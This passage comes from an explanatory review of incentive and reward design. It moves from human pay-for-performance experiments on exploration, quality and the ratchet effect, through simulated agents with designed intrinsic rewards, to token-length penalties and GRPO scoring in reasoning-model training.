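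Ederer and Manso suggest that the profit-share group may have been risk-averse or too pessimistic about other locations. Its more risk-averse participants were less likely to end at the school, but even the less risk-averse ones ended there less often than the late-pay group. The link between risk aversion and final location may also come from something that accompanies risk aversion, such as a different style of reasoning.

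People paid only for late profits might also have taken the rule as a hint that exploring was a good idea. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more participants both profit rules and had each roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those paid only for late profits, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those paid a share of all profits. The rule therefore had a large effect even when people knew it was assigned at random.

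In a second experiment, 30 participants in Los Angeles knew the odds. They looked for gold over two periods. In each period they could stay at home, dig at a familiar mountain with a 50 percent chance of gold, or dig at a new one that had gold either every time or never. Each participant played under all three payment rules. When the new mountain had a 35 percent chance of always having gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first if only the second period paid, but only nine did if both periods paid.

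Most participants who were paid for both periods were right not to explore. Trying the new mountain first and returning to the familiar one after a failure yields an average of 1.025 finds, compared with 1 for digging at the familiar mountain twice, and it takes more effort. Participants received 10 percent of the gold, and Ederer and Manso calculate that exploring would have required a 27 percent share to be worthwhile. Late pay made exploring worthwhile without a larger share, because people earned nothing for digging at the familiar mountain in the first period.

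Late pay can also backfire. When the new mountain had only a 5 percent chance of being rich, 17 of the 30 people on late pay stayed at home in the first period. Given these choices, an employer would earn on average about 59 gold pieces under late pay and 76 by paying people a share of what they found in both periods.

The late-pay rule is a fixed scalar reward if the state includes the period number. Like the worked model's reward for later performances, it gives a completely short-sighted learner no reason to start. But people looked half an hour ahead without difficulty.

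Ederer and Manso also tested what happens when people must earn enough early on to keep playing. They gave 71 more people late pay but ended the game after ten periods if a participant had earned less than 800 francs by then. Participants could reach this target by following the previous manager's advice. They chose other locations only 47 percent of the time in the first ten periods, less than the profit-share group. Another 78 people played under the same rule but would get 250 francs if the game ended early, and they explored 59 percent of the time. Among participants who reached the second half, 65 percent of those offered this compensation ended at the school, compared with 45 percent of those who weren't. That comparison excludes anyone whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared locations after ten periods, the difference was not statistically significant.

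Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026. Much of the original evidence comes from one laboratory's volunteer pool, and the replication should show how much the results depend on that pool.

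### Quantity and quality in factories

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work when the two are substitutes. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 126 workers in five Chinese factories, who did jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers counted each worker's output, but inspected at most 5 percent of the items and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item, so they could measure quality while the workers believed it was as hard to trace as usual.

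After a few hours of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each item above an hourly target set about 24 percent above average output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped, usually the next day. In one session, the bonus averaged 25 yuan for the day, on top of normal pay of 60 to 65 yuan.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16 percent compared with the encouraging letter, and the average defect rate rose from 1.2 to 1.6 percent. Hong and colleagues also estimate a 72 percent rise in defects when comparing each worker with himself or herself, but the size of this estimate is doubtful. They used the logarithm of the defect rate, and because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects and zero has no logarithm, they added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to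 1 percent counts about seventeen times as much as going from 1 to 2 percent. They also found an increase using the plain defect rate, so the bonus probably reduced quality, though not necessarily by that much.

The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid. Among workers on an hourly wage, the bonus increased output by 29 percent and, on the logarithmic measure, nearly doubled defects. Workers who already earned a fixed amount per item increased their output by less than 4 percent, with no significant change in defects. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a statistically significant loss of quality only for hourly workers. The researchers argue that people already paid per item were working close to their limit, so a further bonus changed little. This is plausible, but the factories chose their own pay systems and the tasks differed between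 sessions, so something else about those factories could be responsible.

Workers could also produce more without making more mistakes. The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 percent and had no significant effect on defects in the worker-by-worker comparison. Workers also produced more under the bonus, even after defects are subtracted. They neglected quality much less than Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor does.

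Other experimenters have found no loss of quality, or even a gain. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) describe the evidence for the standard prediction as mixed. In their own experiments, people paid per item produced better work than people on a flat wage. Their explanation is that workers don't know how closely the employer can check quality. An employer who couldn't check would be foolish to pay per item, so workers offered this pay infer that careless work will be noticed.

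The workers in Hong and colleagues' experiment had less reason to make this inference, because they knew from experience how rarely anyone traced a fault. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had earlier given output bonuses for tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also point to a 2014 study by Chetty, Saez and Sándor, who paid referees of an economics journal for prompt reports. The referees reported sooner, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. But their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

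Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether workers expect bad work to be traced to them. That can't explain all of it, since some workers improve quality in return for generous pay even when their income doesn't depend on quality. An employer can't easily observe a musician's practice at home, but can hear its effects in later performances if the employer is still there.

### Paying pupils for reading or for results

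Schools can reward the activities that produce learning, such as reading, or the results, such as test scores. In theory, rewarding results is better if pupils know how to improve them, because they can then choose whatever works best. Paying for activities may work better if they don't know, but pupils may then do the activity without learning much from it.

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2010), a working paper on trials in more than 250 urban schools, concluded that paying pupils for activities raised achievement but paying them for results did not. Fryer suggested that pupils didn't know how to turn their enthusiasm for the rewards into achievement. When pupils in New York were asked how they could earn more, they mostly talked about test tactics, such as reading the questions carefully, and not about studying harder or asking a teacher for help. In the worked model's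 terms, these pupils cared about later performance but lacked a model of their own learning.

The published version, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer 2011), is much more cautious. It covers more than 200 schools in three cities. Pupils earned money for reading books in Dallas, for their scores on interim tests in New York, and for their grades in Chicago. In every city, the difference in state test scores between these pupils and those in schools without payments was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The only significant effect was among English-speaking pupils in Dallas. Fryer adds that the trials had too little statistical power to rule out gains large enough to justify the cost.

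The Dallas result fits the idea that paying for activities works better, but a single significant subgroup is weak evidence for it. Fryer didn't randomly assign pupils in the same city to payments for reading or for scores. The cities differed in the pupils' ages, the size of the payments and much else, so even a clear difference between them would be hard to interpret. In a policy paper the same year, Fryer and Allan (2011) still recommended payments for activities as the best direction for future programmes, citing modest gains in a wider set of trials in five cities.

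*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) reports on trials in 84 schools that varied how many things were rewarded. Pupils in Washington DC earned money for several activities, while those in Houston earned it for mastering mathematics objectives. According to Hong and colleagues, Fryer and Holden found in another 2012 paper that payments harmed unrewarded learning among low-achieving pupils but not high-achieving ones. A programme that raises the average score could therefore still harm the pupils who most need practice.

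### Holding back to keep the standard low

None of these experiments gave people much reason to fear that good results would count against them later. In the factories, for example, the letters described the bonus as a short-term programme with a set target.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, tested for this ratchet effect with students and experienced managers in China. Some participants played firms, and only the firm knew whether it was productive. Others played planners, who saw each firm's output and then set it an easy or a tough target. A productive firm could produce a lot now, or produce as little as an unproductive firm and get the easy target. Many productive firms revealed their type at first, but they held back more as they gained experience of the targets that followed. Firms also held back more when the stakes were higher.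 Describing the game in terms of planners and firms affected the managers more than the students.

People therefore didn't need to foresee the ratchet effect. Someone who plays the same short game many times can learn by trial and error that high output leads to a tough target. The bird graded against its own average would find this much harder to learn, because it has only one life.

Competition can remove most of the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) paired participants as employers and workers. Able workers often restricted their output when neither side could switch partners, but almost stopped doing so when either employers or workers had to compete. An employer who exploits an able worker's high output may lose that worker to a competing employer, and a worker who pretends to be less able may lose the job to a competing worker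 who doesn't.

In those experiments, people chose output levels from a list. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output Restriction and the Ratchet Effect*, had people do a real task instead, and found that they held back when the employer judged each worker separately, but less so when the employer judged the group as a whole. A small change to the earlier two-period example shows why. There, working hard in the first period raised a worker's later target by 4, so a patient worker held back. If four workers share a target equal to their average output, one worker's effort raises it by only 1. He gains 3 in the first period and loses 1 in the second, so working hard is better at any discount factor.

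For the practice problem, a group standard has the same advantage as a slow-moving average, since no single performance affects it much. But it would follow the group's progress rather than the individual's, so a slow learner might see no hope of meeting it. These experiments also don't show whether holding back makes people learn less. A worker who hides a skill usually keeps it, but a learner who improves only by performing well would miss that improvement by holding back.

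### Choosing what to learn without performance pay

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied what people choose to practise when their pay doesn't depend on their choices or their answers. Online participants saw cartoon monsters from four families and guessed which food each monster liked. In three families, the monsters' appearance predicted the food they liked, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random, so nobody could learn them. After trying all four families, participants could choose which one to work on in each round.

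Ten and colleagues then compared models of how people chose. One ingredient was current success, the share of recent guesses that were right. Another was learning progress, the change in that share. The models that fitted best used both. In a simple form, the attraction of an activity is

$$U = a \times \text{current success} + b \times \text{learning progress}$$

People tended to avoid tasks they already did well, which corresponds to a negative value of a. This is a need rule for the time choice, and an invented example shows why it isn't enough. Suppose someone gets 95 percent right on an easy task, 60 percent on a learnable one and 50 percent on the random one, and has recently improved only on the learnable task, by 20 percentage points. With a = −1 and b = 0, the random task is the most attractive, and it stays that way because the success rate on it never rises. If b is 1 instead,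 the three attractions are −0.95, −0.40 and −0.50, so the learnable task is the most attractive.

Byrnes's songbird doesn't need this protection, because it has only one song to practise and can learn it, but a need rule alone would lead a learner that can choose among many skills to practise whatever it can never do. In Ten and colleagues' experiment, people who expected a test at the end tended to choose harder activities, including the random one, where there was nothing to learn, because they were trying to learn as much as possible.

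Chance can still look like progress, as it did in the worked model. The model comparison also can't show that progress causes people to choose a task. Testing that would take an experiment that changed people's apparent progress, for example through false feedback, without changing their actual success.

### Skills that take years

Ederer and Manso's lemonade sellers could find a better recipe within an hour, and Hong and colleagues' factory sessions usually lasted three days. Someone learning the violin may practise for years before anyone would pay to listen. Short experiments can show whether people will accept worse results now for better ones later, but they provide little evidence about discounting over years, because delays of an hour hardly test it. At a constant discount rate, even a person who valued a payment due in a year at only half its amount would discount a payment due in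 30 minutes by about 0.004 percent. Short experiments also miss the long plateaus, the fading of unused skills and the loss of interest that could make people give up.

Longer field studies sometimes give different results from short ones. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied Kenyan schools that offered teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams that counted, but the pupils didn't keep these gains after the programme ended. The teachers had added exam-preparation sessions without assigning more homework or changing how they taught. Measuring only the scores during the programme would have overstated how much pupils learned.

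Studies of research careers cover longer periods but lack random assignment. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Does pay-for-performance distort researchers' innovation behavior?*, used a policy change to study performance pay in Chinese listed companies. They found that it reduced invention innovation and increased utility-model innovation, which covers smaller technical improvements. This agrees with the lemonade experiment, where performance pay also led people to stay with safer projects. But the result could equally be effort substitution, since researchers could apparently earn more by producing more innovations of lower quality.

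*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists with an arrangement closer to late pay. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The paper compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones on ordinary government grants, which have shorter review cycles and more narrowly defined projects. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also produced more papers that attracted little attention, as one would expect from people who took more risks. But the institute had picked them for their promise and funded them more generously, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of later evaluation.

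## Experiments on simulated agents with one reward or several

Experimenters can run a simulated agent through the same life hundreds of times with a different reward each time, which they can't do with a scientist's career and the rule for paying them.

### Searching for the best reward

Designers usually reward an agent for the thing they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the agent's reward as something to search for instead. The designer chooses a measure F that grades a whole life, lets the agent live under each candidate reward r, and keeps the one with the best average grade:

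$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; E\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here h is the history of a life in which the agent learned from r. The agent never receives F. In evolution, F would be reproductive success and r would be an animal's built-in likes and dislikes.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents did something close to practicing. An agent with γ = 0.99 lives in a grid of 36 cells with two boxes. Food in a box escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. The boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, and F is the number of meals eaten. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tried gave −0.05 for being hungry in most situations, but only −0.01 if a box had just opened. Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were empty, and ate at almost their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward that depended only on eating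 had to start learning when the food appeared.

The agent missed no food by playing with empty boxes, because there was none anywhere else, whereas a young songbird has to give up foraging time.

### A bird that can't see far enough

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked which agents need a reward that differs from the designer's goal. They put a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid where walls make each row a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

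The bird sees where the worm is and learns what its moves do. It then considers every plan up to d steps long and takes the first step of the best one. In the worst position, it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If d is 3 and the worm is six steps away, no plan it considers includes a reward, so it rates them all equally and moves at random.

Sorg and colleagues therefore searched over rewards of the form

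$$R = \beta_E \times (\text{just ate}) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is a recency bonus. It is 0 for an action that the bird took there one step ago and 0.95 for one it last took 20 steps ago. The designer's own goal corresponds to β_E = 1 and β_c = 0. For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues found the best weights, then ran the bird 200 times for 200,000 steps with these weights and with the designer's reward.

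At depth 0, the bird moved at random under either reward. From depth 8 up, the designer's reward was already optimal. In between, the recency bonus helped a great deal, because a bird that avoids repeating itself searches the corridors systematically until a worm comes within range. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as one without it that could look two steps further ahead.

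So a fixed scalar reward can make up for a short planning horizon, as it did in the worked model. A potential equal to the best achievable return would also have worked, even for a bird that looked only one step ahead, but the designer would have needed to know the maze. The recency bonus requires only a record of what the bird did recently.

A second experiment shows that the designer's reward can work badly even for an agent that can plan without limit. The bird couldn't see a worm unless it was standing on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. Under the designer's reward, it ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird moving at random would eat about 1,200. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains that it tended to get stuck exploring the same place. With a recency bonus added and the best weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency,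 it ate about 14,900. A bird that kept track of the places it had checked ate about 23,100 under the designer's reward, so the bonus made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

### Curiosity about what can be learned

The recency bonus makes an agent explore, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent learns anything. An agent can also be rewarded for its own prediction errors, so that it seeks out whatever it can't yet predict.

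This reward fails when the environment contains unpredictable noise. An agent that tries to predict coin tosses is wrong half the time however long it watches, so it keeps collecting reward. Yuri Burda and colleagues showed this in 2018 by adding a television to a simulated maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

Barto, Singh and Lewis trace curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. Schmidhuber's remedy for noise was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed this idea in 2007 into a procedure for robots:

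1. The robot divides the situations it meets into regions.
2. In each region, it predicts what will follow its actions and records how wrong it was.
3. It subtracts its recent average error from its earlier average error. The difference is its learning progress there.
4. It usually chooses the region with the most progress, and occasionally another one at random.

If the error in one region has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, progress there is 0.2. The coin's error stays at 0.5, so progress is zero, as it is for anything the robot has already mastered. According to Sorg, robots of this kind first learned what was easiest and then moved on to more complex things.

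In some environments, an agent does better if it avoids places it predicts badly. Sorg and colleagues put a simulated bird in a maze with a dark room covering two cells that its sensor couldn't tell apart, so its model of the room never became accurate. Under the designer's reward, the bird kept going in and out on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward punished the bird for entering places it predicted badly and added a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, so that it would still learn a model. The bird then took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms as it had under the designer's reward. The usual reward for prediction error would have drawn it into the room, whereas a reward for learning progress would at least have fallen to zero there.

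Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that different curiosity rewards make artificial agents react differently to randomness. As their title indicates, they see novelty as a driver of human exploration, and something can be new without being learnable.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Measuring progress is simple with a few regions, but an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language could have thousands of possible goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model (a neural network already trained on large amounts of text) to choose which goals to practise in a text-based world. The model receives a reward of 1 for achieving a goal and 0 otherwise.

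The progress that matters is how much the agent will improve if it practises. Nobody can measure that in advance, so Gaven and colleagues use past progress, as most earlier methods do:

$$P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g) \;\approx\; P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$$

where P_t(g) is the probability that the agent achieves goal g at time t. A second copy of the language model estimates this probability. It learns from recent attempts and their outcomes, and because it places goals with similar meanings close together, one attempt also changes its estimates for related goals. The program keeps old versions of the estimator and takes the absolute difference between the current and an older estimate. It then selects goals in proportion to that difference. Some choices are random, starting at 100 percent and falling to 20 percent.

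Using the absolute value of progress makes the agent return to skills it is losing. If this rewarded the whole agent, it would encourage relapsing and relearning, as the gains-only reward did in the worked model. But progress affects only the choice of what to practise next. The part that carries out the goal is rewarded only for success, so it has no incentive to fail on purpose. Byrnes proposed the same division for the songbird, but with the need rule in place of progress.

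Gaven and colleagues report that only their method produced an agent that mastered every goal without experts first sorting the goals into groups. When experts supplied the groups, an older way of estimating progress did about as well. Stopping regularly to test the agent on every goal gives accurate estimates but is too slow when there are many goals.

### Slow skills

Byrnes objected that an animal rewarded for progress would give up on a skill it learns slowly. Whether an artificial agent gives up on such a skill depends on what competes with it.

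Suppose Gaven and colleagues' agent has 100 goals and makes no measurable progress on one hard goal. Once random choices are down to 20 percent, the agent attempts this goal about twice in every 1,000 episodes. As it masters the easier goals, its progress on them also falls to zero. If it then begins to improve on the hard goal, even slightly, it spends most of its time on that goal. The rule postpones slow skills without abandoning them, because only other skills compete for the agent's time. The bird, however, has to weigh singing against food, which doesn't lose value as the bird gets better at finding it.

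Goals that the agent has never achieved are harder to handle, because after 50 failures it can't tell a goal that needs 100 attempts from an impossible one. Improvement on a similar goal may raise its estimate for the unachieved goal, but otherwise the agent has to rely on its random choices.

A fixed threshold on progress reward makes a learner more likely to give up. In *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration*, a robot practises skills for moving between the states it knows, and turns to exploration when the progress reward for every skill is below 0.1. This first happened after 30 episodes. The robot then found a new state almost at once, had to revise its skills, and started practising again. The threshold works if small progress means a skill is nearly finished. But if a skill only ever improves by 0.05 at a time, the robot will treat it as finished from the beginning.

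Searching for the best reward can lead an agent to learn a slow skill even when an easier activity brings immediate benefits. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent can stay in one corner eating worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm uneaten to another corner and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. The agent's reward function assigns a number to each of three states: having just eaten a fish, having just eaten a worm, and neither.

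For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward leads the agent to eat worms. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it also punishes eating fish, because the agent would have time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, it strongly rewards eating fish and punishes eating worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. Under the designer's own reward, with the most helpful constant added, learning to fish benefits the agent only if it lives about 40,000 steps.

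The difference arises because the agent doesn't yet know how to fish, and worms keep distracting it while it learns. Impatience doesn't explain it. To catch up with a worm-eater by step 26,000, an agent that has learned to fish must catch roughly one fish every 14 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 14 steps away keeps 87 percent of its weight. One fixed reward solves the problem without memory or a second signal, but whoever chooses it must know how long the agent will live and how long fishing takes to learn. Sorg found these rewards by simulating complete lives.

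### Separate modules for separate needs

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compares a single agent with one made of several modules. Both must keep several internal levels, such as energy and water, near their set-points. Each level falls at a constant rate, and the resource for each is most plentiful in a different part of a grid. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful meets that need while its other levels fall. Each agent learns within one life of 30,000 steps.

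Both agents use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action. The single agent has one network and a reward that combines all its needs. The modular agent has a network for each need, with a reward for that need alone. It adds up the networks' estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

The modular agent kept its needs better satisfied than the single-reward agent did, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew. It also explored without the experimenters adding random actions, because it tended to go somewhere else to meet whichever need was getting worse.

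Deep Q-learning is sensitive to its settings, so a fair test has to give each agent its own best learning rate, exploration schedule and network size. Even a fair test wouldn't show that separate rewards caused the modular agent's advantage, because that agent also has separate networks, which can help on their own. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes how agents adapt to change better when they keep several value estimates, for example by training each on a different sample of the same experience. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents with a modular network also generalised better than agents without one. The non-modular agents improved with ten times as much training but still didn't catch up. An experiment could isolate the effect of the rewards by keeping the modular agent's networks and giving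 every module the combined reward.

The single agent could also have a better reward. Singh and colleagues studied an agent that needed food and water and couldn't eat while thirsty, with F counting only the steps on which it wasn't hungry. They searched 3,240 fixed rewards, and the best one gave −0.01 when the agent was only hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty. Agents with this reward learned to alternate between food and water. The difference of 0.04 had to be about right, because some agents with other rewards drank so much that they ate too little. Each need beyond these two makes the right balance harder to find by hand. A recency bonus might also give a single agent the exploration that the modular agent gets from its competing needs.

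Adding up the modules' estimates can also make the agent choose a worse path. Suppose a path to the left leads to 10 units of food, a path to the right leads to 10 units of water, and a middle path leads to a choice between 7 units of food and 7 units of water. The food module rates the middle path at 7, which is right only if the agent then chooses food, and the water module rates it at 7, which is right only if the agent then chooses water. The total for the middle path is 14, against 10 for each of the others, so the agent takes the middle path and gets 7. A single agent that adds up its rewards would rate the middle path at 7, because it can't have both. Byrnes's bird avoids this problem because nothing has to add up its two parts' estimates.

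### A learner that avoids bad news

Byrnes's second case in *Reward Is Not Enough* is a learner whose perception and actions are trained on the same reward. He imagines a man, Ned, whose brain responds to any very bad event by changing all its connections to make that event less likely. While camping in the outback, Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, as the designer intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

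How serious this is depends on what triggers the punishment. Silver and colleagues' squirrel is rewarded for relieving its hunger, so it stays hungry if it mistakes stones for nuts, and therefore has a reason to perceive accurately. Ned is punished for seeing the spider. Suppose seeing it brings a punishment of 2 and lets him escape, while a spider he doesn't see has a one in ten chance of biting him later, which brings a punishment of 50. Not looking then brings an average punishment of 5, so Ned should look if he gives the later bite a weight above 0.4. A far-sighted Ned who knew these numbers would look. But if he learns only from experience, keeping his eyes shut will seem to work nine times out of ten.

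The standard remedy is to train perception to predict what the senses will receive next, and to train value estimates to predict reward. If Ned expects a night worth 5 and gets −2, his estimate moves towards −2, and he gains nothing by keeping it high. Byrnes cites Abram Demski, who describes such a learner as having one subsystem that maximises reward and another that reward must not train. Byrnes thinks early sensory processing in the brain learns only by prediction, but some higher visual areas seem to have their own reward for noticing important things, good or bad. Gaven and colleagues' agent follows the same principle, since its estimator learns from actual successes and failures and gets no reward for reporting progress.

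This remedy should stop Ned from mistaking the spider for something harmless, but it doesn't keep his eyes open, because closing them is an action and reward still trains his actions. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests also applying the punishment when the learner believes a spider is nearby but can't see it. Suppose the punishment is 2 times the probability that Ned assigns to a spider. After the scuttling sound, he thinks there's a 50% chance of a spider, so his punishment is already 1. If he looks, it will become either 2 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 1. Looking no longer increases his expected punishment, and it helps him escape. Accurate beliefs matter here because if reward also trained his beliefs, he could avoid the punishment by no longer believing in the spider.

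Whether training by prediction counts as "more than reward" depends on what "reward is enough" means. If it means that reward has to train every part of the learner, ordinary reinforcement learning already contradicts it. Even AlphaZero, which is Silver and colleagues' best example, trains its estimate of who is winning to match the results of finished games. If the claim means that the designer has to supply only one reward, training by prediction is compatible with it, because the learner gets its prediction targets from its own experience.

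One could also call predictive accuracy a reward and send it to the perception system, but then the learner has two rewards, each for a different part. Combining them into one number for the whole learner would bring the problem back, because a Ned rewarded for accurate predictions can earn that reward by shutting his eyes and predicting darkness. The result in this case depends on which part of the learner receives each reward.

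### From small worlds to large systems

Sorg and colleagues' experiments in a nine-cell maze show that an agent doesn't always do best when its reward equals the designer's goal. Because they changed only the planning depth, they could also show that limited foresight caused the gap in performance in that maze. Small worlds are much less useful for estimating how common or how large such gaps are, because the experimenters built most of them to make a particular limitation matter.

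Sorg and colleagues also used the best reward for the maze with the dark room, unchanged, in another maze where a fan blew the bird backwards. The bird achieved about 95 percent of what was possible there, compared with about 40 percent under the designer's reward. The researchers then turned to an existing problem in which an agent has to swing up a two-jointed arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the one where the agent had the crudest picture of the arm's position.

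*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that the exhaustive search for rewards in the first experiments doesn't scale to larger systems. Each candidate requires many simulated lives, and the number of candidates multiplies with every feature the reward can depend on. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward step by step during the agent's only life. This takes less computation, but the reward rule is no longer fixed.

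The corridor experiment suggests that designed rewards help most when an agent's limits are moderate, since an agent that can't plan at all can't use a better reward and an agent without limits doesn't need one. Sorg argues that practical agents will usually have limits that matter, because the real world is too large to model exactly. But a large model's limits may be quite different from those of a bird that sees three steps ahead. The model starts with knowledge from its training data and may already have learned that practice improves performance. It may also find ways to exploit a reward that aren't possible in a nine-cell maze.

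## Language models: effort per problem and separate rewards for honest reporting

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computing time. The model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to choose how many tokens to write (a time choice) and what to write (a performance choice). In training on mathematics, a program usually compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not.

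This reward doesn't discourage wasted effort. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) mentions two reasoning models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens to work out 2 + 3.

### Charging for tokens

The obvious remedy is to charge for length. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, write the value of spending n tokens on a problem as

$$U(n) = P(n) - \lambda n$$

where P(n) is the chance of a right answer after n tokens and λ is the charge per token. The model should keep writing as long as another token raises the chance of a right answer by more than λ.

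Suppose a model has these chances of success on two problems:

| Tokens before answering | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 40% |

If the reward depends only on correctness, the model should write 10,000 tokens on the hard problem, but it has no reason to prefer 1,000 tokens to 10,000 on the easy one. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, writing 1,000 tokens on the easy problem yields 0.90 and writing 10,000 yields only 0.45, so the model stops early, as it should. On the hard problem, guessing at once yields 0.02, writing 1,000 tokens yields 0, and writing 10,000 yields −0.10, so the model does best to give up and guess.

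A penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens would work for both problems, but the 40 percent figure applies to a model that has already learned to solve the hard one. Suppose that earlier in training, 10,000 tokens raised its chance only from 2 to 4 percent. Any penalty above 0.002 per thousand would then make it guess, and it would produce few of the long attempts it needs to learn from. A penalty of 0.002 would keep it trying, but 9,000 wasted tokens on the easy problem would reduce the reward by only 0.018. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the same mismatch, in which a fixed penalty can outweigh correctness on hard problems and be too lenient on easy ones.

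A right answer earns the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100, so the reward doesn't favor shorter answers. But no answer gets credit for what the model learns from it, so the model has no incentive to spend effort on improving its later answers.

If λ equals the user's actual cost of computing, a fully trained model should decline problems it has almost no chance of solving. But applying the same penalty while the model is still learning is harmful.

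### Scoring each answer against the others

Many of these models learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16, and the training program scores each one against the group. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, give the score of answer i as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores 3.87 and the others −0.26.

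The group's mean is a baseline, like the running average in the songbird's q − m signal. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that a model tried 3,000 problems eight times each. It solved 56.8 percent of them every time and never solved 17.4 percent, so it would have learned nothing from a correctness reward on about three quarters of the problems.

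The model therefore allocates effort only through how many tokens it writes. It doesn't choose its problems, and the training procedure determines how much it learns from each. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the average size of the scores is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when it solves half its attempts, 0.48 when it solves one in 16, and zero when it solves all or none of them. Training thus concentrates on half-learned problems, roughly as a learner rewarded for progress would, but this results from the scoring formula and doesn't require the model to prefer such problems.

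Dynamic sampling, one of the corrections Qiying Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. With the proportions in *The Halt Vector*, the program would have to try about four problems for every one it kept. Each update contains more useful comparisons, but the discarded problems include those the model can't yet solve. More attempts per problem would help with some of these. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of containing a right answer, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance.

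A length penalty also provides a training signal in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because their rewards then differ only by length. If all the answers are right, the model learns to be brief, but if all are wrong, it learns to give shorter wrong answers. Two wrong answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens score +1 and −1 however small the penalty is, because dividing by the standard deviation σ cancels its size. Reducing the penalty on hard problems therefore doesn't help in this case.

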